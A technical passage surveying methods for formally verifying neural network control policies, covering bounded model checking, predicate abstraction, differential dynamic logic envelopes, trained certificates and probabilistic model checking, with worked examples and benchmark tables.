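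Boniol and colleagues store the advisories from the ACAS Xu tables in binary decision diagrams instead of neural networks, using 30 bits to describe each of about 90 million states per table. This shrinks each table from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes without changing any advisory. The diagrams are small partly because they leave out the scores and partly because large areas of each table share the same advisory. Boniol and colleagues used the diagrams to check single decisions, but Bak and Tran's backward search could use them too, since it only requires the policy's advisory in each rounded state.

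## Recurrent policies for a cart, a pendulum and a lander

Bak and Tran could run the collision avoidance networks on every rounded input because each network has only five inputs. A policy with memory usually has too many inputs for this. If a pendulum's policy receives only the current angle at each step, it needs information from earlier steps to determine which way the pendulum is swinging. A recurrent network keeps such information in memory units, whose values it feeds back into itself at the next step. A state of the closed loop then includes all these values, and 32 memory units rounded to ten values each already have 10³² combinations.

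The 2025 framework of Hosseini and colleagues checks policies of this kind against LTL rules without listing states. It turns the loop into constraints, and a solver searches for a run that breaks the rule. The framework allows for several agents, a nondeterministic environment, and agents that observe only part of the state.

### Unrolling the loop

The check is decidable if the rule covers a fixed number of steps and the policy and the environment are both piecewise linear. The checker writes out one copy of the loop for each step, as in the search with a SAT solver, but uses real numbers instead of bits. This is called bounded model checking.

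Each ReLU unit `y = relu(z)` needs a switch d, which must be 0 or 1. If z can only lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, these constraints describe the unit exactly:

- `y ≥ 0` and `y ≥ z`
- `y ≤ u·d`
- `y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)`

When d = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z, and when d = 0, the second line forces y to be 0. The negated rule is also added as a constraint. For "the pole stays within 12 degrees for ten steps", the negation is "the pole is beyond 12 degrees at step 1, or at step 2, …, or at step 10", which takes a few more switches. Together, these constraints form a mixed-integer linear program. The solver always reaches an answer because there are finitely many ways to set the switches, and each setting leaves an ordinary linear program. It may take a long time, since 64 hidden units over ten steps have 640 switches and 2⁶⁴⁰ settings.

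Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, used this approach for recurrent policies. They proved that over a fixed number of steps, a recurrent ReLU network is equivalent to a larger network without memory, so existing verification methods apply. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, describe the two ways Akintunde and colleagues built the larger network. "Input on start" supplies the observations for all steps to the first layer, and extra units carry each one forward to the layer that needs it. "Input on demand" supplies each observation directly to that layer. Input on demand was faster in every experiment because it has fewer variables and constraints. With eight observed numbers per step, ten steps and one layer per step, input on start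 would need 8 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 360 extra values to carry the observations forward.

### Bounds that get looser with every step

The constraints for a ReLU unit use the limits l and u, so the checker has to compute these first. Tight limits save a lot of work because they let the checker identify units that are always on or always off, which need no switch. But in a recurrent network, the limits tend to get looser from step to step.

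Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a small recurrent network whose output is always 0, although interval bounds allow it to be as high as 3 by the third step. Two memory units are enough to reproduce the effect. Both start at 0, and both add up the inputs x, which lie between 0 and 1:

- `a′ = relu(a + x)`
- `b′ = relu(b + x)`
- `output = relu(a′ − b′)`

The two units always hold the same number, so the output is always 0. Interval bounds treat them as unrelated:

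| Step | Range of a′ | Range of b′ | Bound on output | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the rule is that the output never exceeds 2.5, interval bounds prove it for the first two steps but not the third, even though the network's behaviour has not changed.

Linear bound propagation solves this case because it expresses both a′ and b′ as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ after three steps, so the difference cancels. In a trained network, some units switch on and off within the range, and the straight lines that enclose them add a little error at every step. The linear bounds therefore get looser too, though usually more slowly. Hosseini and colleagues combine bound propagation with mixed-integer programming and adaptive splitting, which divides a region into smaller ones when its bounds are too loose to be conclusive.

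### Rules without a time limit

The problem is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps, so the framework uses three methods that each settle some cases. The two-unit network can illustrate these methods.

The first approach is to examine finite runs. Suppose every input is at least 0.1, and the rule is that *a* eventually exceeds 5. After 51 steps, *a* is at least 5.1 on every run, so unrolling the loop 51 times proves the rule. A finite run can also refute a "never" rule by reaching a bad state.

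If the inputs may be 0, the same rule fails, but no finite run shows this. The checker can instead search for a run that loops forever, by adding the constraint that the state at some step k equals the state at an earlier step. Here one step is enough, since an input of 0 takes a = b = 0 back to itself. A run that repeats this step forever never gets above 5.

A run repeats only if it returns to exactly the same state, including the policy's memory. With real numbers, unlike in a finite system, a policy can violate a rule even if none of its runs repeat. For example, a policy that damps a pendulum may bring it closer and closer to upright without ever repeating a state. Repeating runs are easier to find when the environment has choices, because the solver can pick disturbances that return the run to an earlier state.

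To prove a "never" rule for all time, the checker needs an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step leaves. If the set contains no bad state, the loop can never reach one. For the two-unit network, the states with a = b form such a set, because they include the initial state and each step adds the same input to both numbers, which keeps them equal. The output therefore never exceeds 0.

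To check that no step leaves the set, it is enough to consider a single step from an arbitrary state in it, so the constraints contain one copy of the network, whereas unrolling needs one for every step. The hard part is finding the set. No range such as "a is between 0 and 10" works here, because a = 10 and x = 1 lead to 11. If the network halved its memory at every step, so that `a′ = relu(a/2 + x)`, the range from 0 to 2.5 would work, since 2.5/2 + 1 = 2.25. Collecting the reachable values step by step would not find this range, because the upper limits of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on approach 2 without ever reaching it. At some point a tool has to try a larger range and test it.

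| Method | Can prove | Can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Finite runs | "eventually p", if every run gets there within the steps checked | "never p", if some run reaches p |
| Repeating run | nothing about all runs | "eventually p" and "p again and again", if the loop avoids p |
| Inductive invariant | "never p", if the set excludes p | "eventually p", if the set excludes p |

The last entry matters for runs that never repeat. With inputs of at least 0.1, the rule that the output eventually exceeds 0 fails on every run, but the variable a grows at each step, so no state recurs. Only the invariant a = b refutes the rule.

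When no method succeeds, the user doesn't learn whether the loop is unsafe or just lacks an invariant of the kind the tool tried.

### Five steps, then ten

Hosseini and colleagues tested the framework on standard reinforcement learning tasks. In Cart Pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Pendulum, it applies a torque to swing a pendulum up and hold it there, and in Lunar Lander, it fires engines to set a craft down gently. In Simple Spread, several agents must cover a set of landmarks without bumping into each other, so every step of the unrolled loop contains several policies. The time limit was 10,000 seconds, just under three hours.

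They report the first verification results for rules without a time limit in this setting. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) had already described a sound algorithm for such rules and a faster way of writing the bounded problem as a mixed-integer program.

For rules with a fixed number of steps, the lander allows a direct comparison of three successive methods. With the tightest of the angle bounds tested, the running times were:

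| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues, 2019 | 8,649 s | no answer in 10,000 s |
| Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023 | 78 s | 1,392 s |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2025 | 50 s | 396 s |

At five steps, the newest method is 173 times as fast as the oldest, and nearly all of that gain came in 2023. The 2025 paper reports an order-of-magnitude improvement over earlier work on bounded rules. On these two tasks, its speedup over the 2023 method is smaller but grows with the horizon, from 1.6 times at five steps to 3.5 times at ten.

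Doubling the horizon multiplied the time by 18 for the 2023 method and by 8 for the 2025 one. Two measurements are too few to determine how the time grows. If it grows with the cube of the number of steps, the 2025 method would reach its 10,000-second limit at about 29 steps. If each extra step multiplies the time by roughly 1.5, the method would reach the limit at about 17 steps, and a computer a thousand times as fast would add only about 17 more.

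Either way, the horizon is short. The standard lander simulator takes 50 steps per second and lets an episode run for up to 1,000 steps, so ten steps cover a fifth of a second of flight. Marzari and colleagues say that formal verification against LTL rules is intractable for long horizons because of the growth that the rule's automaton causes. The lander's rule is short, so its automaton is unlikely to be the main problem. The extra work comes from adding a copy of the network for each step.

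Making each copy simpler helps to some extent. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a policy without memory into a decision tree that chooses the same action in every state. Each branching point tests one linear inequality, and the conversion prunes branches that no input can reach. Verifying the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times as fast for Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, but only twice as fast for Cart Pole. A constant-factor speedup like this allows a few more steps to be checked before time runs out.

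### Replacing the physics with straight lines

Mixed-integer programs need linear constraints, but a pendulum's acceleration depends on the sine of its angle, and the lander's simulator is a general physics engine that also computes its legs' contact with the ground. The checker therefore uses a piecewise linear approximation of the environment.

The number of straight lines needed to approximate sin θ depends on the range of motion. A Cart Pole episode ends when the pole leans by more than 12 degrees, or 0.21 radians. Within that range, replacing sin θ with θ is wrong by at most 0.0015, so one line works well. For a pendulum that swings all the way round, keeping the error below 0.001 takes 71 pieces of equal width, and the solver has to determine which piece applies at every step. Over ten steps, that makes 71¹⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁸, combinations of pieces, not counting the cases added by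 the network's units.

Small errors can also grow. Without control, a small deviation of the standard pendulum from upright grows by a factor of about 1.2 at each step, so an error in the first step is about seven times as large ten steps later. A good policy counteracts this growth, and the check is partly meant to establish whether a given policy does so everywhere.

A proof about the approximation also holds for the original equations if the constraints allow for the error, for instance by letting the sine take any value within 0.001 of the straight line. The model then includes every run of the true pendulum and possibly others, so a proof of safety is reliable, but an unsafe run in the model has to be confirmed by simulation. If the constraints don't allow for the error, a policy that is safe in the approximation could still narrowly fail in the simulator.

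### Grouping states with predicates

In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann use a method called policy predicate abstraction to prove that no run of any length reaches an unsafe state. The method avoids long chains of network copies. They study planning problems where the state consists of whole numbers within fixed limits and the policy is a ReLU network without memory. An action may have several possible outcomes; for example, a move may succeed or fail.

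In one problem, Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. Suppose the load is a whole number from 0 to 10, crossing with 5 or more is unsafe, and the policy drives onto the bridge if the load is at most 3 and unloads otherwise. A predicate is a simple condition on the state, such as "the truck is on the bridge" or "the load is more than 3". These two predicates sort all states into four groups, which become the states of a much smaller system.

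The small system has a step from one group to another if the policy's action takes at least one real state in the first group to a real state in the second. For the step from "off the bridge, load above 3" to "on the bridge, load above 3", the checker uses a solver to check whether the policy ever drives with a load above 3. The policy never does, so the small system doesn't have this step. The truck can get onto the bridge only with a load of 3 or less, and no state in that group is unsafe.

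The reachable groups together form an inductive invariant. Each solver query involves only one network decision, as when checking an invariant, but there may be very many queries.

A general-purpose solver was far too slow for these queries, so Vinzent and colleagues used Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks. To do this, they first let the whole-number variables take any real value. If no real solution exists, there is no whole-number solution either. If Marabou returns a fractional value, such as a load of 3.5, the checker splits the query into one with a load of at most 3 and one with a load of at least 4, and solves each.

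The policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and each run could take up to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. Besides Transport, the problems were:

- Racetrack, where a car must not hit a wall;
- Blocksworld, where the policy restacks blocks without putting too many on the table;
- the 8-puzzle, where certain positions of the sliding tiles are unsafe.

For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues listed the reachable states one by one. This took less than a second for each Racetrack policy but ran out of memory on all the other problems.

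Bounded model checking didn't get far either. These are the numbers of steps it had covered when the time ran out:

| Problem | 16 units per layer | 32 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle, ignoring move costs | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Transport | 2 | 1 | 0 |

It did find short unsafe runs, such as a one-step violation in Transport, but this took 57 seconds with 16 units per layer and 20,548 seconds (nearly six hours) with 32.

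Predicate abstraction proved the Blocksworld policies safe from every start state, and the 8-puzzle policies safe from 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states. With too few predicates, each query covered a large region of the network's inputs and took a long time. With too many, the number of groups grew rapidly. In Racetrack, the method proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state.

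Vinzent and colleagues also ran ordinary predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy and allows every action. It was usually faster with few predicates because it never has to analyse a network, but often slower with many, because without the policy to rule out most steps it has far more groups to explore. So a fixed neural policy can make a system easier to check than it would be without one, at least when the network is this small.

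### Finding the predicates automatically

In 2022, people had to supply the predicates. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this with a standard technique, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Their method starts with no predicates and uses failed proofs to find new ones.

Suppose the only predicate for the truck is "on the bridge". The small system has a step from "off" to "on", and the "on" group includes unsafe states, so the proof fails. The checker looks for a real run that matches this path, at first ignoring the policy, and might pick a truck that drives onto the bridge with a load of 6. It then runs the network on that state and finds that the policy unloads instead, so the run is spurious. The step exists only because the policy drives in another state of the "off" group, such as one with a load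 of 3. The checker adds the predicate "the load is more than 3" to separate the two states and tries again, and this time the proof succeeds.

For longer paths, the checker also traces the new condition back to the start of the path and adds a predicate for each step. It examines only one candidate run per round, because searching them all would again require a copy of the network for every step. It may therefore miss a real unsafe run at first. The method is still complete, since every round separates at least two states that were in the same group, and there are only finitely many states.

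Of 27 policies, the tool proved 14 safe and found unsafe runs for 6. It reached no verdict on the other 7 within 12 hours. The running times for Blocksworld policies that ignore move costs show how the work grows with both the problem and the network:

| Blocks | 16 units per layer | 32 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 s | 13 s | 82 s |
| 6 | 255 s | 281 s | 5,934 s |
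| 8 | 29,156 s | no verdict | no verdict |

All seven policies with times in this table are safe. Across all the problems, the tool reached a verdict on all nine policies with 16 units per layer, six of nine with 32, and five of nine with 64. Most runs became infeasible at around 80 predicates, although two of the 8-puzzle proofs needed more than 120.

Much of the tool's success came from first exploring the groups that agree with the unsafe condition on the most predicates. With this simple rule, it finds possible unsafe paths sooner and can start refining. Without the rule, it would have solved seven fewer policies.

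Vinzent and colleagues also translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker, and tried six of its methods. None proved any policy safe. On three of the six unsafe policies, nuXmv was 10 to 22 times as fast as the new tool, but the new tool was faster on the other three, which were the Transport policies. All of these unsafe runs had at most four steps, which suits methods that unroll the loop.

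"Safe" has a weak meaning in these experiments because a run ended if the policy chose an action that wasn't possible in the current state, so a policy that gets stuck immediately counts as safe. In practice, people often restrict a policy to the best-scoring possible action, and Vinzent and Hoffmann extended the method to such policies in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (2024). In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2026), Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann replace the yes-or-no question with bounds on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

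The automatic predicates that separate a policy's decisions compare one variable with one number, such as "the load is more than 3". One such condition was enough for the truck because its policy depends only on the load. But a network's decision usually depends on a weighted combination of many variables, so the boundary between decisions is slanted, and approximating it can take many conditions. Vinzent and colleagues leave more precise descriptions of these boundaries to future work.

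## Proving safety for all time with a supplied invariant

Predicate abstraction has to construct an inductive invariant, but for many physical systems, engineers already know one. A car, for example, stays safe as long as its distance to an obstacle never falls below its stopping distance. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, uses such knowledge to prove neural controllers safe for all time. A person proves once that every controller within certain limits is safe, and a verifier then checks that each of the network's decisions stays within those limits.

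### Programs that include motion

Differential dynamic logic (dL) keeps PDL's form `[α]A`, "after every run of α, A holds", along with sequences, choices, repetition and tests, which it writes as `?A`. Its programs can also change numbers and let time pass:

- `x := e` sets x to the value of e;
- `x := *` sets x to any value at all;
- `{x' = f(x) & Q}` lets x follow a differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true.

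A program is still a set of pairs of states. For a differential equation, the pair (x, y) belongs to the set if the motion leads from x to y in some amount of time. Because that time can be of any length, `[α]A` requires A to hold at every moment of the motion. Bak and Tran's search, by contrast, tested for collisions only once per second.

Suppose a car drives at v metres per second towards an obstacle d metres ahead and brakes at 5 m/s². The formula

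`[{d' = −v, v' = −5 & v ≥ 0}] d ≥ 0`

means that it stops in time. At 20 m/s the car needs 20²/10 = 40 metres to stop, so the formula is true for d = 45 and false for d = 35.

No algorithm can decide every dL formula, because the logic can express the undecidable loops described earlier. People therefore prove dL formulas with the proof assistant KeYmaera X, and often supply the invariant themselves.

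### A car that must stop in time

Now suppose a controller chooses the car's acceleration a, between −5 and 2 m/s², at least once per second. The person doesn't write down one particular controller. They write an envelope, a program that permits many different choices:

`ctrl = (a := −5) ∪ (a := * ; ?(−5 ≤ a ≤ 2 ∧ v + a ≥ 0 ∧ d − v − a/2 ≥ (v + a)²/10))`

Full braking is always allowed. Any other acceleration is allowed if, one second later, the car isn't rolling backwards and still has room to stop. In the last condition, the left side is the distance that will remain and the right side is the stopping distance at the new speed.

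The theorem to prove is

`(v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 10d) → [(ctrl ; t := 0 ; {d' = −v, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ 1 ∧ v ≥ 0})*] d ≥ 0`

The star covers any number of decisions, so the theorem has no time limit. Its invariant is v² ≤ 10d, which means the margin d − v²/10 is never negative. The margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/5). Under full braking this rate is zero, because the distance and the stopping distance shrink equally fast. For any other permitted acceleration the rate is zero or negative, so the margin is smallest at the end of the second, which is where the envelope tests it. The margin therefore never falls below zero, and neither does d.

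This argument needs only the derivative of the margin. The same kind of reasoning works in dL for motions whose differential equations have no closed-form solution.

At 20 m/s, the envelope permits the following:

| Distance to obstacle | Permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 70 m | anything up to the maximum of 2 m/s² |
| 65 m | at most 1.08 m/s² |
| 60 m | none (coast or brake) |
| 50 m | brake by at least 2.35 m/s² |
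| 40 m | full braking only |
| 35 m | outside the invariant, since no controller could stop in time |

### From the envelope to the network

The proof for the envelope carries over to a neural controller in four steps:

1. A person proves the theorem about the envelope, or takes it from the literature.
2. A method called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula, the controller monitor, which is true when the envelope permits a given action in a given state.
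3. A verifier searches for a state inside the invariant where the network's action makes the monitor false.
4. If no such state exists, every action of the network is one that the envelope permits. Every run of the network is then a run that the theorem already covers, so the network is safe for all time.

The third step involves no differential equation or sequence of decisions. Suppose a network coasts when the obstacle is at least 70 metres away and otherwise brakes fully. The verifier would find the counterexample d = 70, v = 25. This state is inside the invariant because the car needs only 62.5 metres to stop. But after a second of coasting, the car has 45 metres left, and even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s.

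The verifier does not check the state d = 70, v = 30, where the stopping distance is already 90 metres, because the theorem doesn't allow a car to start there. If we raise the network's threshold to 90 metres and limit the speed to 25 m/s, the check succeeds.

To justify the fourth step, Teuber and colleagues write the network g as a dL program, `a := * ; ?(a = g(d, v))`, which picks any acceleration and continues only if it equals the network's output. Reasoning about this program within dL would be infeasible for a large network, so the verifier does that work outside the logic.

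The monitor usually contains curved boundaries such as v² = 10d, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight lines and divide the input space into non-overlapping pieces. An ordinary verifier then lists the regions where the network might break the rule. Within each region the network is a single affine function, so a solver for polynomial arithmetic can substitute that function and test the exact condition. The solver needs only one variable per network input, regardless of how many units the network has.

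Dividing up the inputs first also avoids much duplicate work. For one collision avoidance network, simply expanding the formula could produce up to 39 trillion cases, whereas the tool needed about 19,000 queries.

### Three case studies

In the first case study, a car follows another car driving at constant speed. Teuber and colleagues trained networks with two and four layers of 64 ReLU units, and the analyses took 47 to 300 seconds. The larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and simulations from those regions ended in crashes. After two more rounds of training that started more often in the unsafe regions, the network was safe except at very small distances, where an emergency brake would have to take over.

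Proving this took 124 seconds. For comparison, four tools that follow the closed loop forwards in time were run on 0.009% of the states. Only one proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for a tenth of a second.

The guarantee for the car is also limited to runs that keep distances and speeds within fixed ranges. The model enforces these ranges with a test after each stretch of motion. A run that leaves them fails the test, so `[α]A` doesn't cover it, just as in PDL it doesn't cover programs that never finish.

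The second case study is an airship that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. The airship didn't crash in 30,000 simulated steps under its network's control, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, which took 4.1 hours to map. Training and simulation both used uniformly random wind, in which the dangerous sequences of gusts almost never occur.

The third is VerticalCAS, the system that issues advisories to climb or descend. It has one network for each previous advisory, with six hidden layers of 45 units. The envelope and its invariant came from an existing dL proof by Jeannin and colleagues. For intruders in level flight, the results were:

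| Previous advisory | Verdict | Total time | First violation after | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 0.04 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 0.08 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 0.97 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 0.36 h | 11,323 |
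| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 1.39 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 0.53 h | 7,846 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the aircraft is climbing on the system's advice when the network outputs an instruction to descend, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

The two "safe" verdicts do not guarantee a safe encounter. When the advisory changes, another network takes over, and six of the eight can break the envelope, so an encounter that begins under "do not climb" can still become unsafe. The analysis also left out "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found violations even for the two "safe" networks.

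### A decidable question

Teuber and colleagues prove that the check in the third step is decidable for every network made of polynomial pieces, which includes all ReLU networks, if the invariant and the monitor are polynomial formulas. The check then becomes a formula of real arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every such formula. In the worst case, their method for ReLU networks takes time on the order of 2 to the power M + N + 2ᴵ, for M conditions, N hidden units and I inputs. A direct translation into real arithmetic would have N + I in the upper exponent, so adding hidden units would increase the running time far more.

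Reachability without a time limit remains undecidable for the same networks. The check avoids this problem because it tests whether the network obeys a particular envelope everywhere in a particular invariant, which is a stronger condition than safety. A safe network can therefore fail the check, as with other step-wise checks.

Some safe loops have no polynomial invariant. If every safe loop had one, we could decide whether any given loop is safe by searching for an invariant and a crash in parallel, but that problem is undecidable. The same argument shows that some safe loops have no safety proof.

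### Certificates that are trained networks

If nobody knows an invariant, a second neural network can serve as one. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) divides such proofs into a proof rule, which lists conditions on a function of the system's state, and a certificate, which is a function that meets them. For safety, the rule could require that the function be positive in every initial state and negative in every unsafe one, and that no step lead from a positive value to a negative one. The states with positive values then form an inductive invariant.

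For "eventually" rules, the certificate is a ranking function, which assigns a number to every state. If the number falls by at least one at each step and can't fall below zero, the process has to end.

A learner and a verifier construct the certificate together. The learner trains a network until it meets the conditions on a finite sample of states and steps. The verifier then uses a solver to search all states and steps for one that breaks a condition. If it finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again. If none exists, the certificate is a proof. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because the verifier rejects any network that breaks a condition.

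*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) uses the same loop to replace complicated physics with a ReLU network, and the solver proves a bound on the network's error. When the solver finds a point where the error is too large, the method also samples nearby points, so that each counterexample helps correct the network across the surrounding region.

### Results on hardware designs

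The largest measured comparisons come from computer hardware. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) start with the usual LTL automaton, which accepts the runs that violate the rule. They then train a ranking function whose value must never rise and must fall whenever the automaton passes through an accepting state. A violating run would pass through accepting states infinitely often, so the value would have to fall forever, which is impossible in a finite system.

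One of their examples is a buffer that fills up to seven packets, empties completely, and starts again. The rule requires it to be full again and again, and empty again and again. A run would violate the first part if, after some point, the buffer were never full. For this case, the trained function is 14 just after the buffer has been full. It falls by one at each step, to 8 when the buffer is empty and to 1 when it is full again. The function is in effect a countdown to the next full buffer, so in every run the buffer must keep filling up.

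During training, each sampled step from state r to state r′ adds a penalty on the function V. The penalty is `relu(V(r′) − V(r) + ε)` if the automaton is in an accepting state and `relu(V(r′) − V(r))` otherwise. It is zero exactly when V falls by at least ε in the first case, or does not increase in the second. After training, the tool rounds the weights to whole numbers, and a solver checks every possible step of the circuit. The check involves only one step at a time, but the proof covers runs of any length.

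Giacobbe and colleagues compared the tool with other model checkers on 194 tasks from ten designs, with five hours per task. Their networks had two hidden layers, of 8 and 5 units. The tool solved 180 tasks. The better of two commercial checkers solved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. The tool solved none of the ten tasks for a video controller, because training got stuck before the penalty reached zero. On a simple data transmitter it took minutes, while three of the other tools needed less than a second. Only four tasks required retraining after a counterexample. Checking took longer than training in 97% of tasks.

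The 2024 method can prove only liveness. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (2025), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues add safety by giving the network a threshold. States with values up to the threshold form the invariant, and the ranking conditions apply only to them. They also train the network with a solver for mixed-integer programs instead of gradient descent. These are the numbers of tasks that each tool solved:

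| Kind of rule | Tasks | New method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 | – |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 | 172 |
| Both together | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 | – |

Trained certificates thus help most with liveness, while the older tools were slightly better for safety alone. The designs are textbook examples, and Giacobbe and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to other workloads.

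None of these circuits contains a trained policy. To certify one, the solver has to handle both the policy and the certificate, and the one-step check is then NP-hard, like any other check of a ReLU network. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier proofs of safety for all time covered neural controllers with at most 30 units in similar settings, while their own largest networks had 270. Abate says scalable methods are acutely needed.

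There is also a theoretical reason why the search for a certificate must sometimes fail. Every safe finite system has an inductive invariant, namely its set of reachable states, but a small network may be unable to represent it. If small certificates always existed, we could settle any safety question about a compactly described system by guessing a network and asking an NP solver whether any single step breaks its conditions. These questions are PSPACE-complete, and most researchers doubt that a guess followed by one NP query can solve every problem in PSPACE. Giacobbe and colleagues note that their approach could in theory cover every case by using a huge network as a lookup table for the whole state space, but that this is impractical for all but toy systems.

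### Proofs written by AI

Writing the envelope, its invariant and the proof used to require an expert, but AI has greatly reduced the effort this kind of work takes. Before that, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A month earlier, Claude had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems (Anthropic, *Formalizing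 Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026).

We don't need to trust the model that wrote these proofs, because a small, separately verified program checks each one and rejects any that are invalid (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). If the model makes a mistake, it only has to try again. The learner and the verifier divide the work in the same way, and researchers have also applied this approach directly to model checking. In *CIll* (2026), a language model reads a hardware design and proposes invariants, which a model checker tests. In *NeuroAbs* (2026), a language model proposes simplified versions of a circuit's statements, and a solver checks that each one still allows everything the original does.

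The library proofs have a narrower scope than the seL4 proof, which concerns what the kernel is supposed to do. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs that call the libraries. Each proof shows that, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, a program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input below 64 megabytes. Such an input can have about 512 million bits, far more than the 128 bits in the pole-balancing policy's state.

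The libraries were still easier to verify than a neural network would be, because programmers write code in parts that each have a specific job. For example, a loop reads one byte at a time and compares its position with the length of the input, so anyone reading the source can see the invariant "the position never exceeds the length". A prover can establish this for every possible input with a single proof, then use it to prove the next fact.

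Trained weights seldom provide such steps. A network brakes in time because thousands of products add up to the right number, and the weights contain no explicit reason why they do. The verifier has to bound these sums and split the inputs into cases, which can take exponential time. An AI could suggest better splits or certificates, but the check would remain NP-hard even if proofs were easy to write. Easier proof-writing mainly reduces the work in the first step, the proof about the envelope, which is ordinary mathematics.

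*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) combines the two kinds of proof by connecting proof assistants with network verifiers. This leaves a weak point, because the proof assistant has to accept the verifier's verdict without checking it unless the verifier supplies a proof that the proof assistant can check.

Engineers can also avoid verifying the network by running the monitor on board. Before each action, a few lines of ordinary code check whether the envelope permits it and substitute full braking if it doesn't. The proof about the envelope then covers the combined system, whatever the network's weights are. A badly trained network will cause many emergency stops, though, while one that has passed the check beforehand will never cause any as long as the model is accurate.

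## Policies in random environments: exact probabilities and sampling

The proofs so far cover every run that the model allows, however unlikely. If the model allows a gust strong enough to bring down any airship, no controller can pass such a check. It is then more useful to ask how often the airship crashes under a given controller, which requires a model with probabilities.

The standard model is the Markov decision process. In each state the policy chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each next state. Fixing the policy removes the choice and leaves a Markov chain, a transition system with a probability on each step. For policies with memory, Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, give every history its own state, which makes the chain infinite. If the policy depends only on the current state, the chain is no larger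 than the original process.

### A chain with four states

Suppose the delivery robot faces these probabilities:

- `hold` at `wait` keeps it at `wait`.
- `go` at `wait` leads to `cross` with probability 0.6, back to `wait` with 0.38 (a forklift comes and the robot retreats) and to `crash` with 0.02.
- `move` at `cross` leads to `delivered` with probability 0.8 and back to `wait` with 0.2.

Both `delivered` and `crash` end the run. The policy picks `hold` or `go` with probability 0.5 each. To get the chain's transition probabilities, we multiply the probability of each action by the probability that it leads to a given state, and add up the results. From `wait`, the robot moves to `cross` with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, crashes with probability 0.01, and stays in `wait` with probability 0.69.

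Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces CTL's `A` and `E` with a probability threshold. For example, `P<0.05 [F crash]` means that the robot eventually crashes with probability below 5%. The checker labels states with subformulas as it does for CTL, except that it has to compute a probability for each `P`. Let x and y be the probabilities of an eventual crash from `wait` and from `cross`:

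- `x = 0.69x + 0.3y + 0.01`
- `y = 0.2x`

The solution is x = 0.04 and y = 0.008, so the formula is true at `wait`.

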